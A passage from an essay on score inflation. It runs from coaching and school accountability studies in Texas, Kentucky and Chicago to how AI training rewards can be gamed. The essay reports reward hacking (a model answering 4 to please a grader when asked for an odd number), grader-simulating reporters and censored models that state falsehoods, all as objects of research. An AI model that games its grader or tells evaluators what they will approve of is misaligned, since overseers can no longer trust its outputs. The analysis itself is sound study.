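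The pupils really have improved on all four topics in the test. An examiner who interviewed them on those topics would confirm the 70% score, and no single question is misleading. The mistake is to treat their average on these four topics as their average on all ten. So checking that a model has truly learned each skill in its metric does not rule out inflation.

### Coaching

Koretz and colleagues use "coaching" to mean instruction that focuses on details of the test that don't matter to the construct. Non-substantive coaching exploits irrelevant elements, such as the format of the questions. For example, a commercial guide to a Massachusetts mathematics test advised pupils to eliminate wrong answers, since spotting these is often easier than finding the right one. This works only with multiple-choice questions, and problems outside school rarely come with answer choices.

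The same series of guides taught a shortcut for questions about right-angled triangles. By the Pythagorean theorem, the squares of the two shorter sides add up to the square of the longest. Examiners generally want whole-number answers, so they keep returning to a few sets of lengths. The guide told pupils to use the "popular Pythagorean ratios" 3:4:5 and 5:12:13 and their multiples. A pupil who has memorized these can answer 10 when the shorter sides are 6 and 8, but may have no idea what to do when they are 2 and 3.

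New York's seventh-grade test made similar tricks possible. Over four years, the state asked five questions about comparing numbers in scientific notation, such as $3.2 \times 10^5$. Four of them showed four numbers and asked which was the largest. Koretz gives a recipe that works for all four: choose the number with the largest exponent, and if two are tied, choose the one with the larger number in front. A pupil who knows where the exponent is written can follow this recipe without knowing what an exponent is.

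Coaching can also involve real subject matter. The Massachusetts guide taught a "third side rule" that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third. The rule is true and useful, but if the construct is knowledge of plane geometry, it is no more important than many other facts the examiners could have chosen, and pupils who drill it will seem to know more geometry than they do. Koretz and Béguin call this substantive coaching and admit that the line between it and reallocation is sometimes vague. In principle, reallocation distorts only the total, whereas coaching also exaggerates performance on individual elements.

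Teaching to a scoring guide, or rubric, can also raise scores without the learning they stand for. In the early 1990s Vermont assessed pupils partly on portfolios of their mathematical work, and researchers there described what they called "teaching to the rubric". One teacher said, "What's in the rubrics gets done, and what isn't doesn't." RAND's *Portfolio-driven reform* (1996) found that the program had real benefits and that teachers regularly taught problem-solving. But the teachers had no common understanding of what mathematical problem-solving was, so they tended to let the rubrics guide their pupils' efforts. When people haven't agreed on what the construct is, they can easily end up pursuing the metric instead.

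A little coaching may make a score more accurate. Young children who have never filled in bubbles on an answer sheet need a few minutes' practice, or their scores will understate what they know.

Suppose teachers in the ten-topic example also coach pupils in a format trick that adds 5 points on the test but doesn't help anywhere else. The score rises by 25 points instead of 20, while the construct still gains 5, so inflation reaches 20. If examiners ask about the same four topics in an unfamiliar style, the score loses only the 5 points from the trick and drops to 70. To expose the other 15 points of inflation, they have to ask about the other six topics. Koretz and Béguin have proposed including both kinds of unfamiliar question in the test itself.

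The style of a question can affect scores even without deliberate coaching. Koretz and Béguin cite a 2004 experiment with mathematics questions from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. Questions that resembled others in both content and style were generally easier for candidates than questions that shared only the mathematical content.

### Predictable tests

Reallocation within a subject and coaching both depend on knowing roughly what the test will cover. Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, stress that even a test whose content began as a random sample of the subject becomes vulnerable if the sample is predictable from year to year. They conclude that no test can simply be "worth teaching to", however good its questions are.

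Test developers have good reasons to make tests predictable. Adapting an old question costs less than inventing a new one, and teachers and parents protest when an important exam contains surprises. Similar questions also make it easier to compare results from year to year. Koretz argues that this predictability often makes estimates of achievement more precise but badly misleading. The hypothetical model judge in the previous section had the same combination of high reliability and low validity.

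Predictable tests inflate a school's scores only if its educators notice the patterns and find a way to exploit them. Many do, using past test papers and commercial guides. Studies of American schools have often found very large score inflation.

### From pupils to medical answers

The framework fits the medical checklist well. An item's test weight is its points divided by the total, and its inference weight is how much it matters to the patient.

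The editing experiment on the checklist comes close to measuring test weights directly, because changing one thing in an answer and recording the change in reward estimates a partial derivative. By that estimate, the key recommendation had almost no test weight, while merely mentioning a listed item had a large one.

A model that reallocated would become genuinely better at what the checklists cover, such as listing possible causes, and worse at what they omit, such as putting the most important instruction first. With non-substantive coaching, it would learn to mention the listed items without doing anything useful with them. Substantive coaching could occur if the model that writes the checklists nearly always included a point about keeping a symptom diary. The model being trained could then learn to recommend a diary to everyone. The advice might be sound, but it would make the trained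 model look better at planning follow-up care than it is.

Either reallocation or coaching could have raised the trained medical model's checklist score while the physicians' score fell, so the totals aren't enough to determine which happened. To find out, researchers would have to take the items that the grader marked as met and check whether the answers handled them well. If they did, the checklist needs wider coverage. If they didn't, adding items would only give the model more chances to earn undeserved credit, and the developers would need to fix the grader first.

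The analogy with schools has limits. A pupil might take a state test once a year, but in the checklist training that Gunjal and colleagues describe, a single pass through the questions would give the policy about 320,000 scored attempts. People in a school also have to notice a pattern before they can exploit it, whereas reinforcement learning can strengthen tendencies too slight for a person to spot. This is a reason to expect coaching to inflate scores more in models than in schools, given equally good tests. But a policy that faces a different checklist for every question can't just prepare for one particular test. It can still learn whatever the checklists have in common and the tendencies of the grader that applies them.

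Incentives in schools also act largely through teachers. Pupils may not know which topics carry the most marks, but their teachers know what else belongs to mathematics and can refuse to drop it. In model training, the reward acts directly on the policy, with no teacher to make that judgment. The developers are the nearest equivalent because they choose the training questions and graders. But they face a temptation to choose training material that resembles the benchmarks they expect others to use to judge the model. This could inflate scores even if the policy never exploited a fault in its grader.

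School hours are limited, so time spent on fractions is taken from other topics, such as geometry. Models have no such fixed trade-off between subjects. Training on one kind of medical question might improve a model's answers to other kinds or make them worse, and developers have to measure the effect. Within a single answer, however, the reader's attention is limited much as school hours are, and every extra item that earns the model points makes the essential instruction harder to find.

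## What school accountability did to test scores

During the 1980s and 1990s, American states and school districts attached more and more consequences to test results, from newspaper rankings to bonuses for teachers. Scores usually rose in the first few years. To find out how much of a rise is inflation, researchers check how much of it also appears on an audit test, a separate, low-stakes measure of the same construct.

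### A district that changed its test

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied third-graders in a large, poor urban district that they had promised not to name. The district used one commercial multiple-choice test until 1986 and a similar one from 1987. It reported results in grade equivalents, on which 3.7 was the national average for third-graders at the time of year it gave the test. These are the mathematics scores of the median school:

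| Year | Test | Grade equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Old test, last year of official use | 4.25 |
| 1987 | New test, first year | 3.7 |
| 1990 | New test, fourth year | 4.3 |
| 1990 | Old test, given by the researchers | 3.83 |

The score fell by about half a school year when the district changed tests, and by 1990 it had fully recovered. But the recovery was specific to the new test. When the researchers gave the old test to 840 pupils that year, the median school scored about four months lower than in 1986.

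The publisher had also issued more recent national norms for the old test. The 1990 result on those norms was 3.7, six months below the official score for that year and equal to the district's score in 1987, when the new test was still unfamiliar. The two tests have different scales, so the match may be partly luck. But it suggests that pupils who faced a test nobody had prepared them for performed at about the same level in 1987 and 1990, while the official score rose by six months.

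To check whether pupils hadn't tried on a test that didn't count, the researchers gave about 136 pupils a parallel form of the official test, with the same design but different questions, a few weeks after the real one. In mathematics the median pupil was at the 78th percentile on both. Low effort on the second test, or prior knowledge of the questions on the first, would have made the second score lower than the first. Practice from the first test might have hidden a small effect of either kind.

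An audit can easily miss score inflation if it uses a parallel form. Fresh questions in the same style revealed no problem, but a different test of the same subject revealed a gap of six months. Developers use the equivalent of a parallel form when they check a model on new questions with checklists written in the same way as the training checklists.

The researchers wrote another test that covered the same content as the official one but used other kinds of question, including open-ended ones. The new questions were harder, so the researchers first gave the test to pupils in two other districts to work out which scores on the two tests were equivalent. Even after that adjustment, pupils scored seven months lower in mathematics and three months lower in reading than on the official test, a gap that a difference in content can't easily explain.

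Reading results were less consistent. The official score fell by eight months when the test changed and had regained only one month by 1990, when the median school did about equally well on both tests. Schools also varied widely. In mathematics, 5 of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower on the old test than on the official one, including one that scored more than three years lower, but another 5 scored slightly higher on the old test.

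### Kentucky and the national assessment

Most later studies used the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) as the audit test. This federal program, which began in 1969, typically tests about 1,750 pupils from 100 schools in each state for a given grade and subject. Each pupil answers only some of the questions, so the assessment can cover far more of the subject than an ordinary exam. Because no pupil or school receives a score, teachers have little reason to prepare for it.

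Kentucky introduced its own assessment, KIRIS, in 1992. Schools could earn bonuses for their teachers by meeting their targets and could face outside intervention if they missed them (Education Week, 1998). *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers* (White, 1997) reported that scores rose in all subjects at elementary, middle and high schools, with the largest gains in reading and mathematics.

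RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*, by Koretz and Barron (1998), examined whether gains on Kentucky's state test, KIRIS, were real. In fourth-grade reading, KIRIS scores rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation in two years, while the state's scores on NAEP, a national test, did not rise. In mathematics, scores rose on both tests, but the KIRIS gains were roughly four times as large. KIRIS relied heavily on written answers rather than multiple choice, but this did not prevent score inflation.

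Kentucky's NAEP reading score later rose, from 211.6 in 1994 to 217.5 in 1998. But the share of pupils whom schools excluded from the test, mostly because of disabilities, also rose, from 3.9% to 8.9%. If the extra 5% would have scored 40 points below the rest, leaving them out would account for 2 of the 6 points. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reported that the gain remained statistically significant after the researcher Lauress Wise used the excluded pupils' KIRIS results to estimate how they would have done. So an audit test can give a misleading trend even if nobody teaches to it, because the trend also depends on who takes it.

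### The Texas miracle

In Texas, pupils had to pass the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS) to finish high school, and the results affected teachers' evaluations. Scores rose so quickly that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared these gains with those on NAEP, using standard deviations to put both tests on a common scale.

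Between 1994 and 1998, Texas fourth-graders' reading scores on NAEP rose by 0.13 standard deviations for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of color, similar to the gains nationwide. Over the same years, the TAAS gains were between 0.31 and 0.49. In fourth-grade mathematics, Texas made unusual progress on NAEP, with gains of 0.25 to 0.43 between 1992 and 1996, but the TAAS gains from 1994 to 1998 were much larger.

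The two tests also showed different trends in the gap between white and Black pupils. In fourth-grade reading, the NAEP gap was about one standard deviation in 1998 and had grown slightly since 1994, while the TAAS gap was about half that size and shrinking fast. The TAAS gap may have shrunk partly because the best pupils were already near the maximum score and had little room to improve. But Klein and colleagues think it plausible that schools with many poor and minority pupils spent more time preparing for TAAS, in which case scores were inflated most for the pupils the policy was supposed to help.

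They also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools a few weeks after the TAAS. Some of the correlations were as follows:

| | Across pupils | Across schools |
|---|---|---|
| TAAS mathematics and TAAS reading | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| TAAS mathematics and another mathematics test | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| The other mathematics test and a science test | 0.55 | 0.78 |

TAAS does badly by Campbell and Fiske's standard because its mathematics score correlated more strongly with its reading score than with another mathematics test. Schools' average TAAS mathematics scores were almost uncorrelated with their results on the other mathematics test. Uniform inflation doesn't lower a correlation, so the most natural explanation is that some schools' scores were far more inflated than others'. The schools were not typical of Texas, and with only 20 of them, the true correlation could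 plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.5, though even 0.5 would be low for two tests of the same subject.

### Which skills improved

If teachers concentrate on what a test covers, gains should be largest on the skills and formats it uses. Jacob (2007), in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, looked for this pattern in the results for individual TAAS and NAEP questions. NAEP requires written answers to some questions and allows calculators or rulers on others, but those differences did not explain why Texas improved more on TAAS than on NAEP. Differences in the skills and question formats tested explained the larger TAAS gains among fourth-graders, but not the trend among eighth-graders.

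The fourth-grade result fits reallocation and coaching well, but something else must have contributed to the eighth-grade gains. It may have been cheating, greater effort on the state test, or differences between questions that were too small for the analysis to detect.

*"Teaching to the Test" in the NCLB Era* (Jennings and Bearak, 2014) used only state tests, from three states. In those states, a few of the official standards accounted for a large share of the marks year after year, and the tests never covered some others. Pupils did better on questions about standards that had carried more marks in previous years. We would expect this pattern if the tests changed the teaching, but it does not prove that they did, because teachers might have emphasized some of those standards anyway for their importance.

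### Gains that better questions would not prevent

Many accountability systems reward schools for the percentage of pupils who pass. Suppose a school has 100 pupils and the pass mark is 60. If teachers raise ten pupils from 58 to 61, the pass rate goes up by ten percentage points and the average score goes up by 0.3 points. If they raise ten pupils from 20 to 50, the average goes up by 3 points but the pass rate doesn't change.

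Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, found that Chicago's schools responded to the incentive to focus on pupils near the pass mark. After the city and then the federal government began judging schools by their pass rates, pupils in the middle of the range improved noticeably, but the lowest achievers did not. The pupils near the pass mark may have learned everything their scores suggested. But people read the pass rate as a measure of how well a school taught all its pupils, and it overstated that. Better test questions cannot fix this because the problem is how the system combines the scores.

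All-or-nothing rewards in reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. If a policy makes 16 attempts at a hard programming problem and all of them fail, each attempt's reward equals the average, so the policy learns nothing from that problem, even if some attempts came much closer than others.

Some educators also cheat. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) searched Chicago's records for classes whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and whose answer sheets contained improbable strings of identical answers. They estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4 to 5% of elementary classrooms each year.

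Blatant cheating on that scale cannot account for most of the inflation in Texas. If 5% of classes cheated and each gained one standard deviation, the state average would rise by only 0.05 standard deviations. In fourth-grade reading, the TAAS gains exceeded the NAEP gains by at least three times that amount. Milder violations, such as allowing a class extra time, are harder to detect and could be more common.

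### High stakes or lax security

In *The Source of Lake Wobegon*, Phelps (2010) argues that lax test security causes score inflation and that high stakes do not. In 1987 John Jacob Cannell, a West Virginia physician, discovered that elementary pupils in every state were scoring above the national average on commercial tests. Researchers have often cited this as evidence against high-stakes testing, but Phelps points out that only one of the tests carried important consequences set by the state. Districts bought the tests and gave them without outside supervision. Staff could look at the questions beforehand, use the same form for years and score the tests themselves.

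Phelps reanalyzed Cannell's data and found no sign that scores were more inflated where the stakes were higher. States whose pupils generally did poorly on achievement tests had the most inflation, whether or not they had a high-stakes program.

Part of this dispute is about what "high-stakes" means. In the 1980s, researchers called a test high-stakes if newspapers published the results. Phelps reserves the term for tests with consequences defined in law or regulations, such as losing a job or a diploma. The test in the 1991 study may not meet his definition, since Koretz and colleagues say only that people perceived it as high-stakes. But Phelps also thinks administrators inflated scores to advertise their own performance. If so, scores can become inflated without any official reward, as long as someone wants them to rise and has a way to raise them.

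The studies differ in how well they can rule out lax security. In the 1991 district, leaked questions or extra time should have raised the official score above the score on the parallel form, but the two were almost the same. In Texas, teachers gave the TAAS to their own pupils, so lax security could have contributed to the gains. Lax security would not easily explain why pupils do better on standards that were prominent in earlier tests, unless questions on those standards also leaked more often.

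High stakes can also lead teachers to exploit weak test security. Neal (2013) explains in *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives* that test developers often reuse a fifth or more of the previous year's questions. A teacher who keeps a copy of the test can drill the next class on those answers. Better security would prevent this, but it wouldn't stop teachers from preparing pupils for a familiar style of question.

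Another objection is that audit tests understate learning because pupils don't try on them. Klein and colleagues reply that if effort on NAEP is low every year, it lowers the scores but not the trend. To explain a growing gap between the two tests, effort would have to keep falling on NAEP or rising on the state test. Rising effort on the state test is quite plausible when graduation depends on the result, but the state score would still have risen without a matching improvement in what pupils know.

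The hardest objection to answer is that two tests never cover exactly the same content. A state that teaches its own standards well might make real progress that NAEP only partly measures. Neal accepts that a gap between two tests is therefore not definitive proof of inflation, but finds many of the results hard to explain without it. The case for inflation is strongest where researchers deliberately matched the content of the tests, as with the open-ended test in the 1991 study. Most of the evidence, however, comes from weaker comparisons between a state test and NAEP.

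### Real gains under accountability

The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 extended test-based accountability to every state. *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Students, Teachers, and Schools* (Dee and Jacob, 2010) estimated the law's effect by comparing states that already had similar systems with states that didn't. It measured achievement with the national NAEP test, so coaching for the state tests is unlikely to explain any improvement.

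By 2007 the law had raised fourth-graders' mathematics scores by 0.23 standard deviations. For comparison, an experiment in Tennessee found that small classes raised third-graders' reading scores by about 0.25. Eighth-graders' mathematics scores also rose, mainly among groups that had previously done poorly. Dee and Jacob found no evidence that reading scores improved.

In fourth-grade mathematics the lowest-scoring pupils also gained, so the neglect of such pupils that Neal and Schanzenbach found in Chicago was not universal. The improvement may have required states to attach consequences to school results. Ho and Polikoff cite early research in which states that only published the results did not get the same benefits as states that acted on them.

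These findings show that pressure on an imperfect metric can improve the construct, and that the result can differ between two subjects under the same law. They do not show that state test scores were accurate, because a state's score could have risen by 0.5 while its pupils' mathematics improved by 0.23.

### The gap since 2009

Score inflation is now part of the standard account of school accountability. Ho and Polikoff's chapter in a leading reference work on educational measurement lists it among the common unintended consequences, along with coaching, cheating and neglect of pupils far from the pass mark.

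*Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison of state tests with NAEP. It covers reading and mathematics in grades 4 and 8 from 2009 to 2024, but excludes the pandemic years from 2019 to 2022 and any case where a state had changed its test. Over two years, scores rose by an average of 0.060 standard deviations on state tests and 0.014 on NAEP. The difference, about 0.045, is roughly half the difference Jacob found in four states in the 1990s and Ho found in 26 states between 2003 and 2005.

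Results varied a lot around the average. Scores on state tests and NAEP rose equally between 2011 and 2013. In the next two years, state test scores rose 0.085 more than NAEP scores, although few states had comparable tests in that period. The researchers do not say how much of the difference is inflation and how much is progress on content that NAEP doesn't emphasize.

The gap did not clearly narrow after 2015, when a new federal law greatly reduced the number of schools under serious pressure. It was 0.056 between 2009 and 2011 and 0.052 between 2022 and 2024. If official consequences were the main cause, the gap should have narrowed. Perhaps the remaining pressure is enough to inflate scores, or perhaps much of the gap reflects differences in content.

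NAEP is better at detecting a general pattern than at identifying which states have inflated scores. Because it tests a sample of pupils, only about half of the variation between states' two-year NAEP trends is real, and the rest is measurement error. State tests have much less sampling error because they include nearly everyone. Reardon and colleagues could estimate a state's true NAEP trend more accurately from its state test than from its own NAEP results, with typical errors of 0.032 and 0.044 respectively. But they first had to subtract the average bias and heavily discount differences between states, and they needed NAEP data to calculate those corrections.

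Without an audit test, real and inflated gains look the same. Fourth-grade TAAS scores in Texas rose sharply in both reading and mathematics, but on NAEP, the audit test, Texas pulled ahead of the country only in mathematics.

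## What it would mean for a model to aim at the construct

A teacher who coaches pupils for a state test usually knows that there is more to mathematics than the test, so we can ask which of the two the teacher is aiming at. But a model may never have learned to tell its metric from the construct. Saying that a model "aims at the construct" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

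### Four readings

Let $C(x, y)$ be the true quality of answer $y$ in situation $x$, and $M(x, y)$ the score a grader gives it.

1. **Agreement.** The model's answers are good in the situations that training covers. Averaged over those situations, $C(x, y)$ is high.
2. **Counterfactual.** Where construct and metric come apart, behavior follows the construct. Take any situation, within a stated range, in which the model could give answer $a$ or answer $b$, and $C(x, a) > C(x, b)$ but $M(x, a) < M(x, b)$. The model gives $a$.
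3. **Representation.** Some variable $Z$ inside the model tracks $C$, even where $M$ moves the other way, and $Z$ drives the model's choices. If researchers altered $Z$ and left everything else alone, the model would choose differently.
4. **Motive.** The model serves the construct for its own sake. It would give the better answer even if it believed that this would bring it no reward or other advantage.

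Agreement is a weak condition. Suppose that for 980 of 1,000 training questions, the best answer also gets the highest score. A model that always gives the highest-scoring answer then gives the best one 98% of the time, and its developers would probably attribute the other 2% to ordinary mistakes. The model satisfies agreement but fails the counterfactual reading on all 20 questions where the two answers differ, which are the only ones that could show it is tracking the score.

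A model that satisfies the counterfactual reading will usually satisfy agreement too if it is capable enough. Capability matters because a model can choose the better of two answers and still give bad advice if both are bad. The model need not satisfy representation, because a large collection of habits, such as keeping answers short when a patient sounds frightened, could produce the right choices across the whole tested range without any variable that stands for quality. Representation implies the counterfactual reading only to the extent that $Z$ is accurate and no other influence outweighs it.

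A model can aim at the construct and still track it poorly. Doctors who bled patients with fever may have wanted only to cure them. A model could likewise aim to give good medical advice but have a poor idea of what good advice is. A model could also track quality very accurately, but only because quality earns it reward.

### The agent that ran right

The standard example of a model that matches the construct in training without aiming at it is the agent in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). It was trained on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points, and nothing else earned any. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it and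 ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles skillfully.

The designers wanted the agent to get the coin, and they rewarded exactly that, so the grader was not at fault. When the coin was no longer at the right-hand end of the level, the agent did badly on both the construct and the metric. A model that doesn't follow the construct may therefore not be following the metric either, but some third thing that correlated with both in training.

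Counting successes alone would have made the agent look better than it was. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent still got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a policy that only cycled through three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only be because the trained agent was better at staying alive.

Langosco and colleagues also looked inside the system, which had an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated how much reward was coming. The critic's estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the coin had no discernible effect on them. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the critic gave its highest values just before the wall, but the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. So the actor had learned to go right, the critic had learned to value the wall, and neither had learned to value the coin.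 The representation reading refers to "a variable inside the model", but a single system can contain several that track different things.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere. But in a maze game where the target was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues found that the agent kept relying on location unless training varied the cheese's position over a fairly large region.

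### Knowing the construct and aiming at it

The coin agent may never have learned what a coin was worth, but other models have the relevant knowledge and act against it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives an example from a late training checkpoint of an OpenAI model. A user asked the model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model concluded in its written reasoning that it should output an even number and answered 4, so it evidently knew that its answer was not odd.

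*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, by Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), studies a less artificial case. The Qwen3 models, from a Chinese developer, often state falsehoods about the Tiananmen protests and other politically sensitive subjects, but occasionally answer correctly. When the researchers asked a censored model to judge whether its own answers were true, it did nearly as well as an uncensored model.

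Here, a model knows a construct if it contains information that distinguishes better answers from worse ones and some method can extract that information. It aims at the construct if that information determines what it does. The censored models know the truth about Tiananmen but mostly don't aim at it when a user asks. A test of whether a model can pick the better of two medical answers measures knowledge, but gives little evidence of which answer the model would give a patient.

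The distinction also affects the remedy. A model needs better information if it doesn't know what good advice is. But Casademunt and colleagues got more truthful answers from the censored models without teaching them what had happened in 1989. They changed how they asked, for example by leaving out the usual chat formatting or by showing a few sample answers first. Training the models on general examples of honesty also worked.

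### Eliciting latent knowledge

Finding out what a model knows is harder when nobody can check the answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, the predictor, takes a possible series of actions and predicts what a camera in the vault will show. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions whose video looks good to them. Many action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might let a thief replace the diamond with a convincing fake, and the video would still look perfect. But to predict that video correctly, the predictor presumably has to work out that the diamond will be gone.

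The natural remedy is to add a reporter, a part that uses the predictor's computations to answer questions like "Is the diamond still in the room?" Developers can train it only on simple cases, where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it stays accurate in hard ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters this training could produce. The **direct translator** puts what the predictor has computed about the diamond into human terms. The **human simulator** predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

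Whenever people judge correctly, the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers and get the same training score. If people sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher, because it copies the mistakes. The two reporters give different answers when a theft fools people, which is the case developers wanted a reporter for. If we treat the truth about the diamond as the construct and human judgment as the metric, both reporters satisfy agreement, but only the direct translator satisfies the counterfactual reading. The human simulator has access to the predictor's knowledge, so its problem isn't ignorance.

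People can label harder cases correctly if they plan the tampering themselves or have AI assistants explain what is happening. But a reporter could then simulate their conclusions, and it would still go wrong wherever the predictor understood something they didn't. Christiano and colleagues also consider penalizing reporters for complexity or for the amount of computation they use, and for each penalty they describe a case in which it could fail. They were looking for a method that works in the worst case, so a single plausible failure rules a method out. Their counterexamples don't show that training is likely to produce human simulators. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

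Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training strategy based only on feedback about an agent's behavior is guaranteed to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. An agent that simulates the evaluation gets the same feedback as an honest one, so the feedback can't favor honesty. The theorem doesn't establish how likely such training is to produce an honest agent, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine the inside of the model. The paper defines honesty as accurately reporting one's beliefs, so an honest reporter with a bad predictor would still give wrong answers about the diamond.

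The main reply is that the problem may be easy in practice. Christiano and colleagues themselves find this plausible at first sight, because the predictor already has to understand the situation, and translating that understanding may be the most natural way to answer. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) offer some experimental support in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. They tell the model during training how good its grader is, and afterwards ask it to answer as if for an ideal grader.

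In one experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point and accepting it earned $s$ points, where $s$ varied between 0.5 and 1.5 and a label in the prompt gave its value. When $s$ was above 1, the model scored more by accepting a wrong answer than by rejecting it. After training, the researchers set the label to zero, a value the model had never seen. It then accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels. The 21.6% is an average over nine training runs. In six of them the model learned to respond strongly to the label, and in the other three it failed to.

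This is a real improvement, but the setting is much easier than the vault. The true answer already earned the most over the half of the training range where $s$ was below 1, so the model only had to continue a pattern, and it presumably already knew how to add. Nobody can provide such a pattern for facts that no grader has ever been able to check. A model asked to satisfy an "ideal grader" might also simulate a cleverer human.

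*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested ways of drawing out a model's knowledge without reliable human labels, or with labels only for easy cases. All the prompting and probing methods it studied did worse when the data had a prominent feature other than truth that they could pick up instead. Combining several predictors helped with some of these features but didn't solve the problem.

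### The pointers problem

The direct translator can exist only if "the diamond is in the room" corresponds to something in the predictor's model of the world. That seems a safe assumption for a diamond. In *The Pointers Problem*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth asks what such a correspondence consists of, and what happens to human values when there isn't one.

People care about things they can't observe. They want strangers on the other side of the world to be happy, and want this to be true rather than just to believe it. A stranger's happiness is a latent variable, a part of a person's model of the world that has to be inferred from what they see. Constructs are latent variables in the same sense.

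Wentworth imagines an AI system that learns what people want by showing them pictures from different possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. People give a low rank to worlds where they notice mass graves, which they will mostly see in pictures of news broadcasts. They give normal ranks to worlds where a genocide went unreported. The system could conclude that people want genocides kept out of the news.

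This is a familiar failure of a metric, but calling the ranking wrong assumes that the thing people care about has a true value that their estimate missed. Wentworth points out that it may not have one. For example, a person may sincerely want ghosts to be happy. If the AI system reasons with that person's model of the world, it inherits the model's mistakes. If it uses a more accurate model of its own, that model may not contain the variable the person cares about. The pointers problem is to say which things in the world, or in another model of it, correspond to the variables in a person's model, and what makes the correspondence correct.

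Describing a variable as "for the construct", as the representation reading does, assumes that the variable tracks the construct rather than the metric. Suppose researchers find a variable in a medical model that correlates closely with physicians' ratings of the model's advice. The variable might track the quality of the advice or only the physicians' approval, and the researchers cannot tell which from the ratings alone.

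Wentworth's own work with David Lorell contains the most developed reply. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents that make the same predictions about everything observable but may explain it with different latent variables. They give conditions under which one agent's variable must also be present in the other's model. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* illustrates them with a biased die. Let $X_1$ be the first 100 rolls, $X_2$ the next 100, and $\Lambda$ the bias in one agent's model. The bias approximately meets two conditions:

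$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda), \qquad \Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

The first equation means that, for someone who knows the bias, the first 100 rolls carry no further information about the next 100. The second means that either set of rolls is enough to work out the bias.

Suppose the other agent is a neural network, and some variable $\Lambda'$ inside it also makes $X_1$ and $X_2$ independent. Once we fix $\Lambda'$, the estimates $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent. They are also equal, because both give the bias. Two independent quantities are always equal only if both are constant, so $\Lambda'$ must determine the bias, whatever the network's internal structure.

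Some constructs, such as mathematical skill, look promising on this account. Mathematical skill should explain why a pupil who does well on one set of problems does well on another, and a long enough set of either kind of problem should reveal it. But the essay on natural latents describes the conditions as a low-level tool, and says that ordinary concepts like cars and trees will probably need more complicated structures. The conditions could help most with the factual parts of a construct, because a decision about how to weigh one good against another doesn't have to match any pattern in the world that another mind could find.

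The method also finds knowledge in a model but doesn't give the model an aim. According to the same essay, a system would have to connect its own goals to the human concept, not just keep track of "quoted human concepts". The censored models show how large the gap between what a model knows and what it aims at can be.

### A construct that nobody has finished defining

In another of the mazes that Langosco and colleagues built, the target in training was a yellow diagonal line. When they then offered the agent a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem in 89% of the trials that gave it a free choice. This was a mistake if the target was supposed to be lines, but not if it was supposed to be yellow things, and nothing in training had settled which. The counterfactual reading doesn't settle it either, because the designers had not yet decided which choice had the higher $C$.

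A definition can also rest on a false theory and still have clear cases. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who think that miasma, or bad air, causes flu. Suppose ten guests fall ill after a party. If a virus was the cause, a system that knows about viruses should probably say that there was miasma, since something real produced the pattern of illness that people use the word for. If someone had poisoned the guests, it should say that there wasn't.

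The report suggests that, for questions with no settled answer, a system could aim at the process by which people will settle them. It would keep people safe, leave their options open and defer to their later, better-informed judgment. A modest version for a medical model would be to follow the standards that the responsible clinicians have agreed on and point out where they have no agreed standard. This only works if the model recognizes which questions are open. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* found that elicitation methods were often overconfident on normative questions, where designers are most likely to have left something undecided.

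### When a model believes its grader is perfect

Suppose a medical model pursues only reward and predicts that its grader will score advice exactly by its quality. It will give good advice, and it will choose a short, clear answer over a long one that an ordinary checklist would favor, because it predicts that the grader will score the short one higher. It needs an internal estimate of quality, and its choices depend on that estimate. As long as it predicts exact scoring, the model satisfies agreement, the counterfactual reading and representation, and fails only on motive.

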